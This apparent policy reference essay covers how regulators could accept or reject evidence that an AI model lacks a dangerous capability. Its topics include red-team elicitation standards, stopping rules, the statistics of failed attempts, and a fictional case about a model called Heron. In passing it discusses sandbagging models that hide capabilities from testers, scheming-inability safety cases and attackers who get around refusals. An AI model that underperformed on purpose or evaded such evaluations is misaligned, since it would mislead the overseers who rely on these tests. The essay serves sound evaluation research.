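The kind of explanation used for the rats' tumours can still count against a particular test result. For example, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers on a test of laboratory knowledge, which raised GPT-6 Astra's score. If a regulator based a presumption on that score, OpenAI could reply that the marking rule had produced much of it. The high score, like the tumours, would come partly from a feature of the test that is absent from the situation the regulator cares about.

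EPA used its rat-kidney criteria to explain away a positive result, whereas a developer defending an AI model usually has to show that a negative result is reliable. EPA's rule about negative studies in two species is therefore the closer precedent, but it depends on long experience of which chemicals such studies detect. AI evaluators have much less experience of what their tests detect, so proposals for rebutting AI presumptions rely on how thoroughly and skilfully people have searched for the capability.

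## Best-effort elicitation with expert red-teaming as a rebuttal standard

A developer who wants to overturn a presumption but can't point to a known mechanism has to argue that skilled people tried to get the harmful result and the model didn't produce it. For this to count as a rebuttal, a rule has to specify who must do the testing, what they must look for and when they may stop.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what such a search must establish. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's version of the inability argument, a red team lists ways people or the model itself could cause a catastrophe, then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that any model able to carry out those plans could also do. The developer trains the model on the proxy tasks and shows that it still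 fails them. The developer must also argue that this training reliably brings out abilities the model has, that the model will not gain the missing ability during use, and that the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the people it stands in for.

A regulator could turn these conditions into a procedure with eight parts:

1. Name the threat and the actor.
2. Choose test tasks at least as easy as the harmful one.
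3. Use a version of the model that does not refuse.
4. Apply prompting, tools and further training.
5. Give specialists a stated budget of time and computing power.
6. Fix beforehand the result that will rebut the presumption.
7. Record the assumptions.
8. List the events that will reopen the question.

### From a threat to a test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* applies this kind of reasoning to hacking. Each threat in the template combines an actor, a route to harm and a target. The full template, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a model helping a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The danger is that the model makes the non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next skill level up. Developers start with the easiest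 threats, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The same logic applies to the test tasks. If a beginner with the model's help cannot keep a harmless laboratory culture alive, they will not manage a dangerous one, so failure is reassuring. Success is much weaker evidence, because the harmful task may be far harder. As models improve and pass the easy tests, evaluators have to write harder ones, perhaps moving from written questions to diagnosing failed experiments and then to supervised laboratory work. Failure at a harder test is still reassuring as long as the test is no harder than the harmful task. Once a model passes the hardest test that meets this condition, the developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable of enabling that threat and has to rely on safeguards.

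This logic fails if an attacker can skip the tested step. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* therefore requires success at the proxy task to be necessary for success at the dangerous one. They think evaluators might be able to show this for human attackers, given enough knowledge of how they work. But a model acting on its own might find a route that no human would take and that doesn't need the tested skill.

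Evaluators should use a version of the model without refusals because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and attackers may find ways around the refusals. But removing refusals can damage a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, mentions an OpenAI model that did better on two such tests with its safeguards than without them. The standard recommends testing both versions.

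The specialists then try to raise the model's score. Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning the "gold standard" for inability arguments. In this method, the developer trains the model on records of people carrying out the proxy tasks. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. If reinforcement learning fails to raise the score, that is weaker evidence of inability, because the training has nothing to reward if the model never tries a good strategy.

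Human demonstrations may also fail to show the strategy that suits the model best. Joshua Clymer, writing for Redwood Research, notes that AI systems on one research-engineering benchmark checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. A model trained to imitate those people might do worse than one using its own approach. The specialists should therefore try several methods and report the best result.

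### Fixing the result and recording the assumptions

The developer and the regulator should agree on what result would rebut the presumption before anyone sees the scores. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In one hypothetical example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. Science students with no further training score 60% on the same multiple-choice questions, which are probably easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to more testing.

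The record of assumptions lets others check whether the conclusion follows from the score. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify three assumptions in particular for an existing model: that they have considered every relevant threat, that the proxy tasks measure the ability to do the dangerous ones, and that the elicitation was adequate. Outside experts would review the justifications. For high-risk systems, development would stop unless the assumptions held "with very high probability".

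That last condition could bring back the problem critics complain about. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a regulator who adopted their rule today would stop most high-risk development. They may well accept that consequence, but the rule works as a rebuttal standard only if it specifies what justification is good enough. For the assumption about proxy tasks, for example, a regulator could ask five independent specialists to look for a way to cause the harm without the tested skill, and accept the assumption if none finds one that the named actor could use.

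The template from Goemans and colleagues includes a place for defeaters, which are specific reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. A defeater for a hacking test might be that the practice networks are unlike real ones. The developer can investigate this, for instance by comparing the two kinds of network. An assessor who objects that better prompting might have worked needs to name a kind of prompting that the team should have tried, or the developer has nothing to investigate.

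### Why the search can end

Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what human adversaries could get from a model by prompting it, adding software or training it further. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model itself might do if something it encounters in use triggers dangerous behaviour.

When the attackers are human, the developer uses a red team as a stand-in, and the team has to be at least as dangerous as the people it replaces. In Clymer's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger than the whole pool of lone terrorists who might misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. Evaluators can compare the two groups' labour and skill without knowing the most the model could do. The search can end once the team has outdone this limited group of people,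 even if it hasn't found the best possible prompt.

If the regulator expects 20 lone attackers to spend 500 hours each, a red team of 100 contractors working 40 hours a week can match their combined 10,000 hours in two and a half weeks. But total hours somewhat overstate how thoroughly the red team has searched, because 100 colleagues may all follow the first promising idea, while 20 attackers working alone may try 20 different approaches, only one of which has to succeed. Dividing the red team into groups that don't share their plans would make the comparison fairer.

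Attackers can also use methods that other people publish, and no red team can match everyone who develops them. Clymer answers that the red team can read the same publications, so it keeps its advantage over a lone attacker if it repeats the test as methods improve.

### States, published weights and autonomous models

That answer doesn't extend to states, whose methods are secret. A developer might recruit former members of an intelligence agency, but could not check that their skills were current. A null result from a team that had good tools and failed completely still shows that the task is not easy, but it cannot show that the team was at least as capable as the state, which the human-bounding argument requires.

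When a model's weights are published, anyone who downloads them, now or later, could be an attacker. A developer probably cannot build a stand-in for what Clymer calls "the entirety of the ML research community". Repeating the tests works for a hosted model, but it gives little protection once the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore expect a safety case for an open-source model to need more foresight about future threats.

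The argument is weakest for what a model might do by itself. The developer has to build a version of the model that represents how badly it might behave in use, and comparing hours and qualifications can't show that this version is dangerous enough. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the model may also be better than any evaluator at using its own abilities.

Clymer explains why some causes of a low score are easier to remove than others. A model may keep an aversion to harmful tasks even after it is trained to be helpful with everything, but this aversion would probably affect many tasks, so a developer who includes some dangerous ones in the training is likely to remove it. Sandbagging could be confined to the few tasks that matter most, so general training might not remove it. He also describes a model that learns from experience over a month of continuous work. Developers might be unable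 to train a model for that long, so further training would not bring out this ability in a test, although it could appear in use.

The standard is therefore best suited to rebutting presumptions about misuse of a hosted model by people whose skills and resources evaluators can exceed. A regulator could leave the other presumptions in place, since these tests do not settle them, and require safeguards.

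### When effort is enough

"Best effort" could mean whatever the developer happened to do, in which case an afternoon of prompting would rebut the presumption. It could also mean everything that anyone could have done, which would make the presumption impossible to rebut. A regulator can avoid both problems by adopting a stopping rule.

The simplest rule is a fixed budget, such as six specialists for 12 weeks and $50,000 of computing power. The developer knows the cost in advance, and the search is certain to end. But a developer could waste the budget by hiring weak specialists, making them wait for access or running the same prompt thousands of times. And as prices fall, a computing budget that once seemed generous may soon be within any attacker's means. The regulator can limit these problems by setting qualifications, counting only the hours in which the specialists had working access,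 and revising the amounts every year.

A second possibility is to match or exceed the attacker's resources. This follows most directly from Clymer's argument, but a developer could name a conveniently weak attacker. A lone beginner with 40 hours is much easier to outdo than five biology graduates with a year and a rented laboratory. The regulator should therefore define the attackers and use the same definitions for every developer. Nobody knows exactly how much time and money real attackers would spend, so the regulator would be partly estimating this and partly deciding how much protection to require.

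The specialists could also stop when further effort yields little, for example when doubling the hours spent raises the best score by less than two points. This rule depends on how the tested model responds and doesn't require a guess about attackers. But a developer can satisfy it by repeating a method that has stopped working, and it can mislead honest evaluators too. No model completed AISI's 20-hour network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who recorded only complete attacks and doubled the allowance four times, from one million tokens to 16 million, would have seen no gain and stopped too soon. Scoring partial progress would help, as would requiring results from several different methods to level off before the search ends.

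The three rules work better together. The attacker's resources set the minimum effort, and the specialists then continue until their scores level off or they reach a fixed limit on effort. If the scores are still rising at that limit, the presumption stands, and the developer may apply again with a larger budget. Every search therefore ends with a verdict. The verdict depends on facts about the model, which passes if its scores level off far below the rebutting result but not if they are still rising near it.

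### What independent review adds

The developer pays for the search and profits if it finds nothing, so someone else should check how hard the team tried. Clymer and colleagues recommend that third-party experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that evaluators read it alongside the developer's safety case. They also suggest that regulators fund red-teaming organisations, so that as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. An inquiry into the crash of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, first proposed risk cases to focus evaluators on finding possible failures. Safety arguments often leave out an important threat, and evaluators may not notice.

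Reviewers can do more if they control part of the search. A rule could reserve a fifth of the budget for methods the reviewers choose after reading the red team's records. Developers would then have less reason to avoid a promising method, because they would expect the reviewers to try it. This helps less if the developer picks reviewers who hope to be hired again, so the regulator should appoint them.

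Reviewers also need limits, because the search could again become endless if they can always ask for one more experiment. They should be able to reject a rebuttal if the team broke the agreed procedure, if a defeater held up under investigation, or if the reviewers got a higher score using their own share of the budget, but not because of a general feeling that the model might be capable of more.

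### What existing texts require

The AI Security Institute (AISI) template is the closest to a complete inability argument, but AISI considers it a good argument only for systems with low enough capabilities. As test results approach the threshold, evaluators become less sure that the tests measure the real danger, that the threshold is in the right place, and that the model isn't deliberately underperforming. AISI staff expected safety cases for more capable systems to rely on safeguards as well.

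Clymer and colleagues similarly rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but expect them to scale poorly because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous ability, such as earning enough money online to keep itself running. Even for weaker systems, they recommend a wide safety margin, measured by how far the model is from succeeding at easier versions of the dangerous task. The template and the framework describe how to argue for safety, but neither sets a number of hours, a score or a date at which an assessor must accept the argument.

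STREAM has the most detailed requirements for describing elicitation. For full marks, a developer must report the prompts, tools and any further training in detail, along with the limits on time and tokens. It must also describe how rigorously its team tried to get around safeguards, for example by reporting the time spent. Other criteria cover disagreements over what the results mean and the findings that would disprove the developer's conclusions. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can give it to an independent party who vouches for it. But STREAM grades only the quality of the report, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. The first version covers benchmarks but not red-teaming, so a regulator would have to extend it before using it for this standard.

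The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more official weight. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. In that chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they should continuously assess and reduce severe risks, before and after release. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must also sort risks into tiers with built-in safety margins and decide whether each risk is acceptable before going further.

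The code also requires independent external evaluators. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption saves money because one rebuttal can cover several models. However, it relies partly on similar benchmark results, and two models with similar average scores can differ on the one task that matters.

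Developers' own frameworks are the least definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" left important decisions open. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better in practice, and some have revised their frameworks since. A framework combining the best practice of every company would have scored 54%, so companies could avoid much of the weakness by adopting methods that others already use.

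None of these texts shows that the available tests are good enough. In May 2026, AI safety researchers met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff from AI companies and government institutes, contributed to the resulting statement. They judged that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour found in a test is usually only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

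This is a serious objection to any claim that red-teaming proves a capability is absent. It is weaker against a rebuttal of a bounded claim, and it matters less for weak models. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though they add that even for GPT-2 it is hard to rule out danger from later modifications. A developer with a leading model in 2026 has a harder time rebutting the presumption, especially for hacking, where OpenAI has already concluded that GPT-6 Astra has the dangerous capability. The standard is likely to be most useful for less capable models, and for the listed threats that leading models are still far from enabling.

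### A fictional case

This case and its numbers are invented. A developer called Tarn has built a mid-sized model, Heron, and wants to offer it through its own servers. The regulator's list of presumed capabilities includes helping beginners make a biological weapon. Until Tarn rebuts the presumption that Heron can do this, Tarn must block a wide range of biology questions, including many that students and nurses ask.

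The regulator writes the presumption as a bounded claim that, at some time in the six months after release, access to Heron would raise the success rate of science graduates without laboratory training by at least five percentage points, compared with using the internet alone. Each graduate has eight weeks to complete a set of ordinary laboratory exercises with a harmless organism. Biosecurity specialists confirm that these exercises are easier than carrying out the real threat, partly because the organisers supply the equipment and participants don't have to hide what they are doing. The five-point threshold is a policy choice. The regulator expects any benefit to be much smaller on the real task, but cannot measure how much smaller.

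Tarn prepares a version of Heron that doesn't refuse and checks that it answers everyday biology questions as well as the normal version. Six specialists then spend 12 weeks trying to make it a better laboratory assistant. They write prompts, connect it to reference works and train it on records of experts diagnosing failed experiments. Its best score on a set of unseen diagnostic questions is 31 out of 100 after four weeks, 38 after eight and 39 after 12. Under the agreed rule, the specialists may stop when four more weeks add less than three points.

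The independent reviewers notice from the records that nobody showed the model photographs of the experiments. They spend their share of the budget adding photographs, and the score rises to 44. Further work on the photographs adds only one point, so the search ends. The participants in the trial will use this improved set-up, so that the result doesn't depend on whether beginners discover it themselves.

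The trial has 1,000 participants, over six times as many as the real laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, because a smaller one could easily miss a difference of five points. Of the 500 people with only the internet, 45 (9%) finish the exercises. Of the 500 who also have Heron, 50 (10%) finish. The difference is one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.6 to 4.6. Tarn and the regulator had agreed that the presumption would fall if the whole interval lay below five points, so Tarn has rebutted it.

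The regulator lifts the restrictions on those biology questions for six months, for this version of Heron on Tarn's servers. The decision does not apply to other entries on the list or to what trained virologists could do with the model. It relies on a forecast that public methods won't overtake the reviewers' set-up within the six months, which Tarn records as an assumption. The regulator says it will reopen the case if the model is changed, its weights are stolen, misuse is credibly reported, or a public tool raises the diagnostic score by more than five points.

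Such a plan needs people to watch for these events. For attacks that nobody foresaw, Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer monitors both its own system and the wider threat, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and will respond effectively. Clymer and colleagues would have outside auditors monitor whether a safety case still holds and revoke the certificate if it doesn't. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), developers in other industries start the safety case when they begin building a system and maintain it until they retire the system.

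In the fourth month, a hobbyist publishes a free program that lets a model monitor laboratory work through a camera and interrupt when it detects a mistake. Tarn's monitoring team tries the program with Heron, and the diagnostic score rises from 45 to 58. The regulator restores the presumption that day, and Tarn starts blocking the biology questions again while it repeats the trial. This time, 9% of participants with only the internet finish the exercises, compared with 17% of those who also have Heron and the new program. The difference is eight points, with an interval from about 4 to 12, so the presumption and the restrictions remain in place.

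The first trial had correctly measured what the reviewers' set-up could do, but the forecast for the next six months was wrong. Beginners had access to both Heron and the new program for the few days between the program's publication and Tarn's response. If Tarn had published the weights, beginners would have kept that access.

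## How much evidence a failed attempt provides

A regulator who accepts failed searches as a rebuttal has to decide how many failures are enough. One failure is weak evidence, but a thousand may be strong evidence or almost none. Fairly simple arithmetic explains most of that difference.

### What zero successes rule out

Suppose testers give a model n independent attempts at a task and it fails every time. Its true success rate, p, could still be above zero. A model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The standard upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

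(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate were above this bound, the run of failures would have been less than 5% likely. For more than about 30 attempts, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of attempts. This approximation is known as the rule of three.

| Failures without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 28 | 10.1% |
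| 29 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

It therefore takes 29 failures to put the success rate below 10%, and nearly 3,000 to put it below one in 1,000. The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the failures, not an estimate of the rate. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts has a 56% chance of failing 29 times in a row.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often a single run misses a problem. It studied accidental damage by AI agents working in simulated company databases, not dangerous capabilities, but the same arithmetic applies. In 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time on average. A follow-up with other models found 57.5%, but Khurdi considered its five such combinations too few to confirm the first result. The most capable model caused damage on one task,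 in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, testers would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

Medical researchers use the same formula when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against inferring from such a small trial that a treatment is harmless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The formula accounts only for the number of patients. For an AI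 model, it likewise puts an upper limit only on the success rate of the method that testers used.

Attackers can also retry. A success rate of 9.8% is consistent with 29 failures, and at that rate ten independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success.

For tasks with several stages, the risk from repeated attempts depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a test in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models attempted a task with four stages. Testers started each model ten times at the beginning of each stage, and all 40 attempts failed. From these results, the paper calculates how many attempts a model could make in use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. The result is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the start, but only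 10 if the model keeps the stages it has completed. An intruder who keeps control of each computer after breaking into it is closer to the second case. Both figures assume that a model is no more likely to pass a stage in use than in the test, which the test did not check.

### What counts as one attempt

These formulas require independent attempts, and red-teamers rarely work that way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) counts 100 prompts as one attempt if an expert chooses each after reading the last answer. If the expert's basic idea is wrong, the prompts are likely to fail together. Counting them as 100 attempts gives an upper bound of 3% on the success rate, while counting them as one gives 95%. A second attempt requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

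Benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request, so their prompts can overlap too. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 and the results within each family are slightly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. This correction is rough, but any positive correlation within families makes a clean result more likely by luck.

A related problem is that a test can count either harmful responses or the prompts that produce them. Kaur describes a test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all. Anthropic judged that the model gave a harmful response to four of the prompts, one of which worked in about half of its samples. It did not report the total number of harmful responses, so a reader can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes work, but not the share of responses that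 are harmful.

### When a test is too small for its conclusion

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a hypothesis test. Testers start by presuming that the model's success rate is at or above a threshold, then try to reject that presumption. Twenty attempts are too few to reject a threshold of 10%, because even if all 20 fail, the test can't rule out success rates up to 14%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reanalysed published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too little statistical power to reject the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

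A regulator with a 10% threshold could require 29 failures in 29 attempts, or allow one success in 46. Either way, a model with a 10% success rate has less than a 5% chance of passing. But the longer test has more power, meaning it is more likely to clear a model that really is below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 2% passes the shorter test 56% of the time and the longer one 77% of the time, so developers of acceptable models benefit from longer tests. The developer has to choose the test in advance, because a model with a 10% success rate would have about a 7% chance of passing if the developer could start with the shorter test and switch to the longer one after a success.

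A sequential test lets testers check results as they come in without raising the error rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on driver-assistance systems, describes the best-known version, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald. Testers track a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. They stop when the ratio is high or low enough to favour one hypothesis.

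Suppose a regulator wants to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 2% rate, with at most about a 5% chance of error in each direction. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio of the 10% rate to the 2% rate by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, and each success multiplies it by 0.10/0.02, or 5. The developer passes when the ratio falls to about 1/19, which takes 35 failures in a row. One success raises the number of failures needed by about 19, and two successes at the start end the test against the developer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that sequential testing can reduce the average number of attempts by up to 40% when the capability is absent. This reduction would be most useful when each attempt is a campaign that takes specialists several weeks.

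### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models compared the success rates of two groups. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

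AI could have affected the completion rate even though the difference was not statistically significant. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduction of about three-quarters and an increase to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

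After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. These analyses suggest a modest benefit, though the pooled estimate is weaker evidence because it was not planned from the start. The trial was not designed to find the most that AI could do, and 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

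Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that trials like this should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. When a result is not significant, they recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers must show that the effect lies within limits they fixed beforehand. They give a fivefold increase in performance as an example of a worrying effect. The laboratory trial's interval ends at 2.62, so the trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase for these participants and models, but it does not rule out a twofold increase. The trial would also have failed the rule in the fictional Heron case, which required the whole interval for the difference to lie below five percentage points. The trial's interval for the difference extends to six or seven points, depending on how it is calculated.

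Testing several capabilities at once requires another correction, which makes the starting assumption harder to reject. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming that a model is dangerous, so the correction makes it harder to declare the model safe. One version they give divides the permitted error among the tests, so with ten capabilities each one needs 51 straight failures instead of 29 to rule out a 10% success rate. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss studies that start by assuming AI gives no benefit. In those studies the same correction makes it harder to declare a model dangerous, so they want researchers to report the uncorrected results too.

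### How a null result changes the odds

A release decision should usually depend on how likely the danger seemed before the test, but a confidence bound does not. If a model can barely write a sentence, a few failed attempts are enough to dismiss the idea that it can design a weapon. Kaur's method accounts for this prior likelihood using odds, the probability that a model is dangerous divided by the probability that it is acceptable. A 30% probability of danger gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

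Let q1 be the probability that a test procedure gets a harmful result from a dangerous model, and q0 the probability that it gets one from an acceptable model. An acceptable model need not be harmless, so q0 can be above zero. If the procedure fails in n independent trials, the odds of danger are multiplied by:

[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

The table applies this formula to Kaur's illustrative rates, starting from a 30% probability of danger.

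| Procedure, with no harmful result | q1 | q0 | Odds multiplied by | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 25% |
| One expert campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 4.5% |
| Five expert campaigns | 90% | 85% | 0.13 | 5.3% |
| Five expert campaigns | 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% |

The failure of one campaign that usually succeeds on dangerous models and rarely on acceptable ones provides more evidence than the failure of 520 prompts that almost never succeed on either. Kaur calculates that matching it would take about 4,400 such prompts. The procedure in the last row works equally well on both kinds of model, so its failure is no evidence about which kind it was used on. If a red team advertises a 90% success rate on dangerous models, readers also need its success rate on acceptable models to interpret its failures.

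Fixed prompts provide much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. If dangerous models answer 1% of prompts harmfully and acceptable models answer 0.5% harmfully, 520 prompts without a harmful answer divide the odds that a model is dangerous by about 14. The evidence weakens as harmful answers get rarer, because a dangerous model becomes more likely to produce none during the test. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical limit. If a dangerous model would answer fewer than about 14 prompts in a million harmfully, and an acceptable one half as many, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer would not halve the odds.

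The formula also applies to the laboratory trial if a significant result counts as a detection. Suppose the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 5% chance of reporting a significant benefit if AI had no effect. A non-significant result then multiplies the odds that AI has the doubling effect by 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67. A 30% probability of that effect would fall to about 22%. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling, because the group without AI did slightly better, but much of the original suspicion remains.

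Kaur reports that a null result is almost no evidence about whether a model could produce harm under any procedure. The ratio is about 1 however many prompts testers use, because a model that can produce the harm only in rare circumstances would probably pass the test too. Kaur's conclusion agrees with the logical point that failures cannot refute an unrestricted claim, but it goes too far if the tests include strong campaigns. Some models that are dangerous under some procedure would also be dangerous under the one testers tried, and a failed attempt makes those cases less likely. It barely weakens the suspicion that only an untried method would work.

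### When every search has the same blind spot

The following example and its numbers were invented for this reference. An assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A red team searches for the capability and does not find it. Assume that a search never finds a capability that isn't there, so q0 is zero and q1 is the detection rate.

If the detection rate is 80%, the capability is present but missed with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and absent with probability 0.7. The chance that it is present, given the failure, is 0.06/0.76, or 7.9%. If the detection rate is only 40%, the chance is 0.18/0.88, or 20.5%. The red team reports the same result in both cases, so the assessor needs the detection rate to interpret it.

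Repeating the search with other teams adds a lot of evidence that a capability is absent if each team would miss it for different reasons, but they may all miss it for the same reason. For example, every team might have ended its run of the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack before the model had used the 30 million tokens it needed to succeed. A sandbagging model could also hide the capability from every team.

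Suppose that 10% of models with the capability would get past every repetition of the search, but a single search still detects 80% of all models with the capability.

| Failed searches | Probability of danger if misses are independent | Probability of danger with a 10% shared miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 4.1% |

With the shared blind spot, the probability never falls below 0.03/0.73, or 4.1%, however many teams repeat the search. A third team's failure lowers it only a little, and a fifth team's hardly at all. A developer who treated five failures as independent would report a risk about 300 times lower than the evidence supported.

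### What each mistake costs

Whether 4.1% is low enough depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay an acceptable one. If it is L times as bad, releasing has the lower expected harm when the odds of danger are below 1/L. Kaur uses the same rule to decide how much evidence a null result must provide.

If the prior odds are O and the shared miss rate is s, repeated failures can bring the odds down towards O × s but no further. Repetition can therefore rebut the presumption only if:

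s ≤ 1/(L × O)

In the example, O is 0.43 and s is 0.10. If L is 10, the limit is about 0.23, which is above s, so the presumption can be rebutted. A single failed search with an 80% detection rate is enough, because it reduces the probability of danger to 7.9%, below the assessor's threshold of 9.1%. If L is 100, the limit is about 0.023, which is below s. Repeating the search can't rebut the presumption, because the probability has to fall to about 1% and repetition can't reduce it below 4.1%.

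At L = 100, as the critics describe, the developer can repeat the same search for ever without getting permission to release the model. But it could add a second kind of search whose blind spot is unrelated to the first one's. If that search also has a shared miss rate of 10%, only 1% of dangerous models would get past both, which is below the limit. The developer could also reduce L, for example by keeping the model on its own servers. If an assessor treats a missed danger as infinitely bad, however, any shared miss rate above zero is too high, so the presumption amounts to a ban.

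The calculation also makes an assessor's objection easier to test. An assessor who accepts that L is 10 and the prior is 30%, but still refuses release after many failed searches, must believe that those searches would all miss the capability in more than 23% of the models that have it. The developer can dispute that figure with evidence from other models.

People may reasonably doubt whether anyone can supply these numbers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered using likelihood ratios in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* to judge Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They decided against publishing figures because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They used verbal ratings instead, judging that the tests gave moderate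 support to claims about the tested tasks but only weak support to claims about the model in use. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable as a discipline, though its outputs were not directly useful.

Despite this objection, a release decision often doesn't require a precise prior. With a shared miss rate of 10% and L = 10, repeated failed attempts can rebut the presumption if the prior is below 50%. With L = 100, the prior must be below about 9%. Two experts who put the prior at 15% and 45% would therefore agree that the presumption can be rebutted when L is 10 but not when L is 100. They would reach different verdicts if L were 20, because the prior would then have to be below a third.

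The shared miss rate is harder to agree on. Testers cannot learn it by repeating the search on the same model, because the results are the same whether every search missed the capability or the model lacks it. To estimate it, they have to try their procedure on models known to have the capability.

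## Whether elicitation finds capabilities known to be present

Researchers call a model a positive control when they already know it has the capability testers are looking for. Medical laboratories similarly run a sample known to contain a virus alongside patients' samples, and if the test misses the virus, they don't trust the negative results.

For AI, the control has to be a model that has an ability but does not normally show it. Researchers mix several such models with others that lack the ability and give them all to testers, who don't know which is which. If the testers find the ability in 16 of the 20 models that have it, their measured detection rate is 80%. With only 20 models, the true rate could be as low as 60%, but the test still gives an estimate of how often testers miss the ability. The models without the ability are included to measure false alarms, since a team that reported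 the ability in every model would have a detection rate of 100%.

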